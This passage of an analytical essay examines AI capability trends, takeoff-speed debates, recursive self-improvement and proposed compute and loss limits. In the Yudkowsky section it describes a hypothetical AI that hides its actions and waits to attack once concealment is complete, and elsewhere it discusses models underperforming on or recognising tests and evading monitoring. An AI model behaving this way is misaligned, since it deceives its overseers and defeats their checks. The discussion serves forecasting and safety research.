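OpenAI's scores rose very quickly for seven months, then kept rising at about twice their pace before the surge. Anthropic's pace hardly changed. Many of these scores are uncertain by several points, and the choice of start and end models affects the rates, but nostalgebraist seems to be right that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's.

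The second half of the argument is less secure. Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that Anthropic was already gaining a lot from reinforcement learning by February 2025, well before its trend broke. Anthropic may have expanded that training much further later in the year, and one would expect METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers if the others had sped up earlier. But METR offers other explanations for the gap, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

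Reinforcement learning and AI assistance could both have contributed to the steeper slope. The difference matters for forecasts because assistance could keep increasing the slope, while a switch to a new kind of training might increase it once. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* includes an argument that if the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning soon ended, they would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

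### What kind of change, and how late people saw it

None of these cases is good evidence of a true jump. The closest is OpenAI's gain from GPT-4o to o1, which Epoch AI fits as a one-off rise between two lines. But o1-preview, released between the two models, scored 135, almost exactly halfway between GPT-4o's 128 and o1's 142. This one extra measurement splits the rise into two smaller steps, so the rise looks like a steep stretch followed by a trend break.

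The slope of OpenAI's loss has changed, but this will count as a trend break only if it lasts. If gw is right, it may be a steep stretch that ends when the backlog does. For Anthropic, METR found that a jump alone could not account for the data. dprkay showed that a jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, would also fit quite well. People can therefore look at the same plotted scores and disagree about how much of the gain came at once.

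Recognition was slow in all three cases:

| Change | Approximate start | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in horizons and ECI scores | April to October 2024 | Suspected in March 2025, tested in April 2026 |
| Faster gains at Anthropic | October 2025 | November 2026 |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | November 2026 |

Epoch AI dates a 90% increase in the ECI's growth rate to April 2024 and a 40% increase in the growth rate of METR's time horizons to October 2024.

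Secrecy caused part of the delay. OpenAI could see its loss figures as it trained each model, but outsiders had to wait until it published them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

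Even if every result were published immediately, some delay would remain, because a change of slope takes time to stand out from noise. Suppose an index has been rising by 8 points a year, the pace doubles to 16, and each score could be off by 4 points either way. Six months after the break, a new model is only 4 points above the old line, which could still be measurement error. After a year, the gap is 8 points. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that corresponds to tasks about three times as long as the old trend predicted. A developer still using the old slope to schedule its tests would have underestimated its models for the whole year.

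## The argument that AI progress will be gradual

A developer that is late to notice a change in the rate of AI progress can still catch up if no single step is very large. Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on that condition. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

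The assumption of approximate continuity does not limit how fast ability can rise over calendar time. DeepMind thinks AI systems might automate AI research and speed it up enormously. Suppose each doubling of research effort adds 5 points to some measure of general ability, and automated researchers fit six doublings into a month. Ability would rise 30 points that month, but approximate continuity would still hold because each doubling added only 5. It would fail if a single doubling added all 30.

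### What the assumption allows

If approximate continuity holds, DeepMind's safety methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems. The company can prepare for the abilities it expects from the next few increases in scale, test its methods on each new model, and leave more distant problems for later. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking. It also counts on users to discover abilities that its own staff have missed. The less predictable progress is, the more DeepMind has to prepare for, and in the extreme case it considers adequate protection impractical.

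DeepMind can accept some sudden gains, on three conditions:

- They are not too large. No model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- They are not too frequent. Surprises are rare enough that the company can afford an emergency response to each.
- They are not too general. A surprise affects one narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses probably still stop it from completing real tasks.

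The condition on size assumes that severe harm requires a model to carry out complex plans reliably. This is reasonable for a long covert operation that one mistake would expose, but less so for an attacker who can easily make many attempts and needs only one to work.

DeepMind argues for approximate continuity from four premises: large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve, scores on broad benchmarks rise without large jumps, dramatic gains on single tasks are rare, and the proposed mechanisms for future jumps are unlikely to produce them.

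### Jumps in the history of technology

When thousands of people work on a technology, they divide the problem into many parts. If 100 parts each contribute 1% of the performance, doubling one part's contribution raises the total by only 1%. If the parts depend on one another, like stations on an assembly line, speeding up one station adds little output because the slowest one still limits the line. People also tend to make the easiest improvements first, which leaves fewer large ones to find.

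An assembly line can still speed up suddenly if one station has been holding up all the others, because fixing that station releases every improvement people have made elsewhere in the meantime. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar case. In 1919, Alcock and Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the record passenger ship. Planes had been getting faster gradually. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of the trend for ships had it been able to cross. But gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until planes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so.

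The AI Impacts study that DeepMind cites for its first premise, led by Katja Grace, examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, meaning progress that came at least ten years early. These came from 63 separate events, but only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both longer than a century and a clear departure from the earlier trend. One of the ten was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a discontinuity of about 7,000 years.

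AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these numbers as a loose upper limit on how often technology jumps in general. Grace nevertheless concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

In the average trend, the chance of a large, clear discontinuity was about 0.1% per year, but such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress. On these figures, a jump is unlikely in any given year, but the odds that a particular advance, such as AI that can do all of AI research, will arrive in a jump are about one in seven. Those odds are more relevant to safety planning than the yearly chance.

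The study gives only indirect support to the idea that heavy investment prevents jumps. Trends in the features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. That fits DeepMind's reasoning, since a feature is usually not the main thing people are trying to improve. But Grace listed the effect of effort itself among the questions the project had not yet answered.

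Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years or more. But ten years is a very high threshold for AI. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. On that trend, a jump worth two years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 11 and still not count as a discontinuity in the study, while a jump worth ten years would multiply it by more than 100,000.

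### Benchmarks and proposed mechanisms

The evidence on broad benchmarks is stronger, since forecasts of average scores have mostly had modest errors. DeepMind's report also cites Ruan and colleagues' finding that a single measure of general competence rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of training compute.

Most reported sudden gains on single tasks are smaller than 50 percentage points, and very few go from chance to above 90%. But studies of these gains usually keep prompts and tools fixed, and DeepMind warns that better elicitation might produce larger jumps. If someone outside the model's developer finds a technique that works through ordinary access, every user could suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety. Project Naptime's scaffolding produced a large gain of this kind for GPT-4 Turbo.

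DeepMind bases its premise about future mechanisms on reviews that found the arguments for jumps weak. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers, among others, the argument that a developer could copy the first human-level system onto many computers at once. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied, and that a new audio player causes no upheaval because it replaces one that is only slightly worse. Copying therefore makes an existing jump bigger but doesn't create one. Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that nobody has found. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps were still rare. It is unconvinced by the arguments for a jump but considers the question open.

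Of the objections to gradual progress, DeepMind takes threshold effects most seriously. A certain level of coherent reasoning, for example, might unlock many abilities at once. DeepMind replies that other technologies have thresholds too, and jumps are still rare. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Atlantic flight was a jump caused by a threshold. Someone with good reason to think a threshold lies ahead should consider a jump more likely than usual.

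### The worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made an influential case for gradual progress in 2018. He defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, according to AI Impacts. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes about 19%.

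"Slow" is a relative term. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that the takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream view implies.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. If many people want the thing and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. A company that could make a fortune from an extremely capable AI system could have made a smaller fortune from a weaker one some months earlier, so it would have had a strong reason to build the weaker one. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about the period before powerful AI exists. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then.

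### Yudkowsky's objections

In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions usually come first but denied that they have to matter. He pointed out that nobody had launched a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and reached a tenth of its transactions. He added that a weaker AI system might have little effect on the economy because laws and institutions hold back its use. He expected ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI system suddenly killed everyone.

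Yudkowsky's view doesn't require a true jump. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of the resulting learning curves to be very steep when a system first starts working. Soares did not think the key point was that systems would leap as they learn.

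According to a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, Soares and Yudkowsky both expect that people will be able to draw curves after the fact on which AI progress looks continuous. But they don't expect these to be the curves with the most practical impact, and don't think anyone can pick them out in advance. Kulveit replied that he could equally expect jumps on dimensions that nobody cares about. The disagreement is about whether progress will jump on the important dimensions.

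Intercontinental missiles show that people can sometimes identify the right curve beforehand. In 1957, the first such missile raised the record speed for sending a weapon across the Atlantic from about 290 knots to about 10,000. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cover that distance, and rockets were improving faster than planes. Grace thinks someone who watched both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump, but they would have had to be watching rockets when ships and planes had set every earlier record.

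Yudkowsky also argued that a process can be continuous without looking smooth to people. Suppose an AI system gradually gets better at hiding what it does. While it can hide only 95% of its actions, it has a reason to behave well and wait to attack until it can hide all of them. The improvement from 95% to 100% may be gradual, but the system's overseers would see good behaviour followed by an attack.

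Another of his examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which broke the previous trend in playing strength. Christiano attributed such jumps to a lack of earlier investment. A large team can easily overtake a few hobbyists, but he expected a jump to be much harder in an industry that already spends vast sums. Kulveit adds that the Go jump looks much smaller when one plots strength against learning effort instead of time. This supports DeepMind's decision to measure progress against inputs, but anyone who had prepared for the old pace of progress in Go would still have been surprised.

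### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains can also do physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability.

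Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology. AI Impacts doubts that humans were disproportionately better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids. A trait that is not being selected for can change abruptly when it happens to become useful. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful at every stage. On this view, a breeder selecting apes for technological ability would have produced animals somewhat worse than humans at technology long before producing humans.

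Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the jump in human capabilities to culture. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so the next generation inherits little beyond genes. Human culture passes on part of what each generation has learned, so knowledge can build up thousands of times faster than genes change. If this new channel between generations caused the jump, AI developers have no reason to expect a similar one from small improvements to a model.

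These replies weaken the analogy considerably, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's main point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change had very large effects, so such changes are possible. Pope's explanation also leaves open whether AI systems could still gain a comparable channel, such as a much better way to keep what they learn while working.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a thought experiment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* Suppose people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation until they succeeded. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' progress should be much more continuous than our ancestors' was. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run the experiment, so human evolution is weak evidence for either side.

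### A new algorithm that learns in two days

Christiano's argument about investment is weakest for an approach that almost nobody is working on. One such approach would be the new algorithm that goes from preschool level to superintelligence in its second day of training, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed in the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*. Byrnes used it to show that continuous progress can give people none of the benefits that Kulveit expects from continuity, but he did not call it realistic.

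The scenario would also violate approximate continuity. On the same hardware, a second day of training only doubles the total compute, so one doubling would take the system from a small child's level to far beyond any adult's. DeepMind says it would have to reconsider its whole approach if the method of building AI changed fundamentally. It thinks a new technique within the current method is unlikely to cause a large jump, but doesn't rule it out.

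Kulveit answers that the developer could stop at roughly human level, but this works only if somebody tests the system often enough. Anthropic's 2024 rule called for a full assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute. Under that rule, a developer that last tested at the end of the first day would not have to test again until the end of the fourth, two days after the system became superintelligent. With hourly tests, compute would increase by at most 4% between tests. But the developer would have to start hourly testing before anyone knew that the new algorithm was special, and the system would have to show its real ability in the tests.

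Byrnes actually expected a slower transition. He thought researchers were already developing parts of the necessary algorithm, and that once the parts came together, systems would go from preschool level to superintelligence in perhaps a year or two. He doubted the extra time would help much, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would prevent a pause.

Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping in that case. AI might become good at manipulating people, or frighten them in some other way, before it could do everything a human can. Companies would also have less reason to take the final step if more limited AI services were already bringing large economic benefits. Anthropic's November 2026 pause gives this view only limited support, because it applied to general releases and Byrnes's worry is about training.

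### The premises against 2025 and 2026

Since DeepMind published its argument in April 2025, there has been no large jump in the overall trends by AI Impacts' measure. The sharpest known break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. At seven times the old rate, nine months bring as much progress as a little over five years did before. That is less than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity, and it came from several models.

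OpenAI's gain between GPT-4o and o1 in 2024 was smaller by this measure. OpenAI gained 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in seven months. At its earlier pace, that would have taken about three years, so the discontinuity was roughly two and a half years.

Broad indices have also risen without a clear jump, as DeepMind expected. But its assumption that ability would rise "fairly smoothly and predictably" has held up less well on predictability. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled after October 2025, and Cotra found within a month that her forecast for 2026 was too low.

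Whether this counts against approximate continuity depends on how one measures the inputs. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so ability has been rising faster relative to compute. DeepMind could answer that research effort also rose because AI systems were doing more of the research, and that may well be correct. But nobody has published a consistent measure of research effort that includes work by AI, so a defender of the assumption can explain almost any surprising gain by an unmeasured increase in effort.

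The premise about single tasks is harder to judge. OpenAI's results in research mathematics look surprising, but without comparable scores from weaker models, we can't tell whether the ability jumped or climbed steeply. Anyone who needed to prepare would have been equally unprepared either way.

AI assistance with research, one of the mechanisms that might produce future jumps, already seems to be speeding up progress, and DeepMind had allowed for that. An overhang, another possible mechanism, fits DeepMind's argument less well. If OpenAI really accumulated two years of pretraining improvements before it could use them, research effort rose for two years with little visible effect on loss, and then much of the effect arrived within months. Ability would have been flat and then steep relative to research effort, even though people worked steadily throughout.

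The largest gains seem to have been in programming and mathematics, which fits DeepMind's condition that surprises should not be too general. That condition was reassuring because a model's other weaknesses would limit what it could do in practice. Those weaknesses limit a model less in hacking and AI research, which consist largely of programming.

### Continuous, slow and safe

Progress can be continuous without being slow, even by Christiano's definition. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI may have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, its production quadruples every year, and the rest of the economy stays the same:

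| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Other output | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| World output | 100 | 103 | 115 | 163 | 355 |

If AI output grows at a steady rate, but world output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, Christiano's definition still counts this as a fast takeoff. Conversely, slow economic growth doesn't show that AI ability is rising gradually, because regulation or slow adoption can keep a jump from showing up in the economic figures.

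Slow and continuous progress can still be unsafe. One participant in the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out that, however gradual progress is, there will be a first system that is able to kill everyone. Its developer can't let it have that option during training or testing, but it may have that option once it is in use. The previous day's system may have been almost identical and behaved well, but it never had that option, so its behavior is weak evidence of what the new system will do.

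## Gradual causes with sudden effects

Even if AI ability grows smoothly with the work put into it, its effects can arrive abruptly. One cause is feedback. When AI systems do the research that improves AI, each gain can shorten the wait for the next. Another is a threshold in the world, such as when many problems are about equally hard and become solvable at about the same time.

### When AI does the research

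The statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1959. He thought machines would probably not be very useful until they were nearly able to design better ones, so there would be little time between having no very good machine and having a great many. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's report, analyses the feedback with a growth equation from economics:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

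*A* is the efficiency of AI software, and the left side is its proportional growth rate. *I* is research effort, and λ determines how strongly growth responds to it. β determines how much harder improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling *A* halves the growth rate for the same research effort. θ is a constant.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* = *cA*, and the equation becomes

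$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ equals β, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2<sup>β−λ</sup>, and the times add up to a finite total, so *A* would reach infinity by a fixed date. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research, and this last case occurs when *r* is greater than 1.

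A simple case has λ − β = 1 and growth that starts at 50% a year. With *t* in years, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.5*t*):

| Rise in efficiency | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (years) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Research done (years of work at the starting pace) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before the two years are up. It could still hold for several doublings, which would be enough to cause trouble.

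### Estimates of the returns

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. It measures effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day, and converts gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below 1, the threshold for unlimited acceleration, but by only slightly more than one standard error, so the chess data suggest that acceleration would be limited but don't rule out the alternative.

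The estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, which would imply explosive growth, but this calculation is valid only when both grow steadily. Efficiency didn't, partly because it jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the authors of papers:

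| Field | 5th percentile of *r* | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 | 1.44 | 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.58 | 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 1.28 | 3.54 | 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.25 | 1.08 | 3.10 |

DeepMind describes these medians as above 1, but not significantly so. The exception is SAT solvers, whose whole range is above 1. This exception deserves little weight because, with one data point per field, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

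In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that AI does all the research and estimate how strong the feedback is now. They multiply three quantities: how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI ability, and how strongly AI ability responds to software efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

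They set the first quantity to 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use data in which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep up the pace of progress, each point would then have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on how much engineers report that AI speeds up their work. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but keeping up the pace then takes twice the effort.

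This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the required gain per point falls from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. They also think the gain per point has been rising.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. With their figures, the product is about 0.6. An extra 1% of progress from other sources, such as hiring, would eventually lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold.

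Feedback above the threshold may also be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's compute use by 90% would reduce the total to 55% of its original level, and eliminating it would reduce the total only to 50%. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely. Early on, a growth spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of a much longer acceleration.

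### Computers and people as bottlenecks

The growth equation models research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same computers can't run a thousand times as many experiments. DeepMind concedes that leaving this out makes the equation overestimate growth. It replies that the equation also underestimates growth by holding the stock of computers fixed, when that stock will probably grow.

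These two errors may not cancel out, because software can improve faster than companies can pay for and install new computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute. In its baseline model, the two are good substitutes, so feedback could continue without compute limiting it. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, extra labour is of little use without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

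Human labour could also become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: each computer does more research, and fewer tasks require a person. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on each improvement at their old speed, research becomes only ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

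### Smooth in effort, abrupt in time

In the worked example, each doubling of efficiency takes the same amount of research, so approximate continuity holds throughout. But the fourth doubling takes only an eighth as long as the first.

Suppose AI capabilities double after twelve months, then after six, then after three, and a safety team needs six months to prepare for each doubling. The team finishes six months early the first time, just in time the second, and three months late the third. DeepMind expects to need a lot of help from AI with safety planning and monitoring. If that help sped up the team's work, progress that looked abrupt on a calendar would look more gradual relative to the preparation done for it.

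This helps only if safety work speeds up about as much as the research it must keep up with. If one of the team's six months goes to decisions that only people can make, the team will always need at least a month, but the fifth doubling takes about three weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. Verifying that a model isn't hiding anything is much harder, so safety work may well speed up less.

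*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and people's means of controlling it. The gap widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than control. The paper points out that a widening gap is not necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may still have an adequate margin. But if each doubling of AI's capabilities takes half as long as the last, people have much less time to notice that the margin is running out.

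### Many problems of similar difficulty

Ability can also have abrupt effects while rising at a constant rate. Suppose the difficulty of a large set of problems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A system solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability:

| Ability | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

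Each step adds 10 points of ability, but the step from 70 to 80 adds about 2 percentage points to the share solved, while the step from 90 to 100 adds 34. The curve gets steeper there but doesn't jump. At its steepest, one point of ability adds 4 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, it would add 20.

The difficulties of well-known open problems may cluster more tightly at the easy end than in a bell curve, because mathematicians have already solved the easier problems. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are scarce, since most possible questions are too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach much. An AI system could therefore improve for years without solving any good open problems, then solve many soon after overtaking human mathematicians.

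### Mathematics in 2026

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a good baseline for what the leading models could do. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. Results then came almost daily, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In October, OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 open problems at once.

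djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was lower than 32.

If results rose in proportion to gains in ability, ability would have had to grow at least 16 times as fast as in the record year, and no published measure shows growth close to that. If the difficulty of the problems follows a bell curve, much less growth is needed, since going from 2% of problems solved to 34% takes a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 16 points higher than Claude Fable 5 on the company's capability index, which would be enough if the problems' difficulty had a standard deviation of about 10 points on that scale. Nobody has measured their difficulty this way, so the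 calculation shows only that a steady rise in ability could have produced the burst.

The number of attempts also rose sharply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which it very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, OpenAI had said in August that the tokens used to find ten earlier solutions cost about $2,000 in total. No human mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 problems, but a company whose model solves one in ten can collect hundreds of results whenever it decides to try. Earlier models might have solved some of the October problems if anyone had asked them to.

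Solving one problem can also make others easier, which the bell curve leaves out. A week after OpenAI's May result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Four other papers in the October release cite its new result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out.

The evidence suggests that the models had not just learned one trick that happened to suit many problems, such as finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classified 21% of the October results as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

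Steady gains in ability, many problems of similar difficulty, and mass attempts can together plausibly explain most of the burst. The models may also have improved faster at mathematics than at other things, which a broad index could hide. The success rate provides a partial test. If the problems' difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, a model that makes progress on 9% of 4,000 problems is about 1.3 standard deviations below their average difficulty. A further gain of one standard deviation would raise that share to about 37%, or nearly 1,500 problems.

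The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, followed intermediate steps that gave little warning of it. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on the centre line of a strip. One paper in the October release ruled out zeros in a quarter of that strip, while mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin sliver. The number theorist Frank Calegari had not imagined anyone proving so much without also proving the full hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

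### From ability to harm and benefit

How fast harm or benefit grows depends on how fast ability rises and on how much difference each gain makes. In the bell-curve example, if ability rises 10 points in a year, the share of problems solved can go from 16% to 50%. If feedback doubles the pace, the share can go from 16% to 84% in the same year. A forecaster who predicted the ability curve perfectly would still need to know where the problems cluster to predict the share solved.

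Solving a problem is also only one step towards benefiting from the answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he was confident that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

Finding flaws in software is likewise only one step towards harm. *Q* (2026), METR's review of how much the discovery of flaws has sped up, found that the number known to have been exploited was growing much more slowly than the total number known. Defenders may be fixing the new flaws in time, or attackers may lack the skill or the motive to use them.

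If the delay is due to attackers' lack of skill, it could end abruptly. Developers and security researchers have already removed many of the flaws they could find in widely used software, so many of those left may be only slightly too hard for humans to find. An AI system slightly better than the best human experts might then find a great many of them. If attackers can't yet turn most flaws into working attacks, a modest gain in that skill could also make many unrepaired flaws usable at about the same time.

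## Limits meant to keep each advance small

If nobody can show that the next model's abilities will be close to the last one's, developers or governments could try to keep each advance small by limiting some other quantity. Compute and pretraining loss are the main candidates because a developer can measure both during training, before anyone knows what the model can do. But a limit on either keeps gains in ability small only if ability follows that quantity closely.

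### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by training compute. According to 机器之心, both laws make safety duties mandatory above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold doesn't limit how far a new model may go beyond the last one.

Even for that purpose, the threshold has to identify the most capable models, and it may no longer do so. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had used far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without passing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, although it would still need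 a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A hard cap on training compute would have had the same weakness. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed never training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because models might outscore the best humans on BIG-Bench at about that point. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been within that limit.

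A fixed threshold also becomes looser every year. If software efficiency triples annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years from now will match one trained with 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. At the same rate, that tenfold reduction would make up for about two years of better algorithms, and then the threshold would need to be lowered again.

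### Pachocki's common limits

Limits based on pretraining loss avoid part of this problem, because loss falls when a developer finds a better pretraining algorithm as well as when it uses more compute. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone.

Pachocki proposed such limits on 22 November 2026. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program or person reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to recognise tests more often.

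KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki names himself. One is that each company measures loss on its own data. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000 nats, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI staff quickly replied to Manheim, saying that adjusting for this would not be hard and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet. The problem looks solvable if someone independent measures loss on a shared set of texts.

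Another weakness is that loss doesn't reveal what a model can do. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower loss. Suppose one model picks the right answer out of two 70% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 60%. A second is right 80% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. The second is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.63 for the first, because its confident mistakes add so much to the average.

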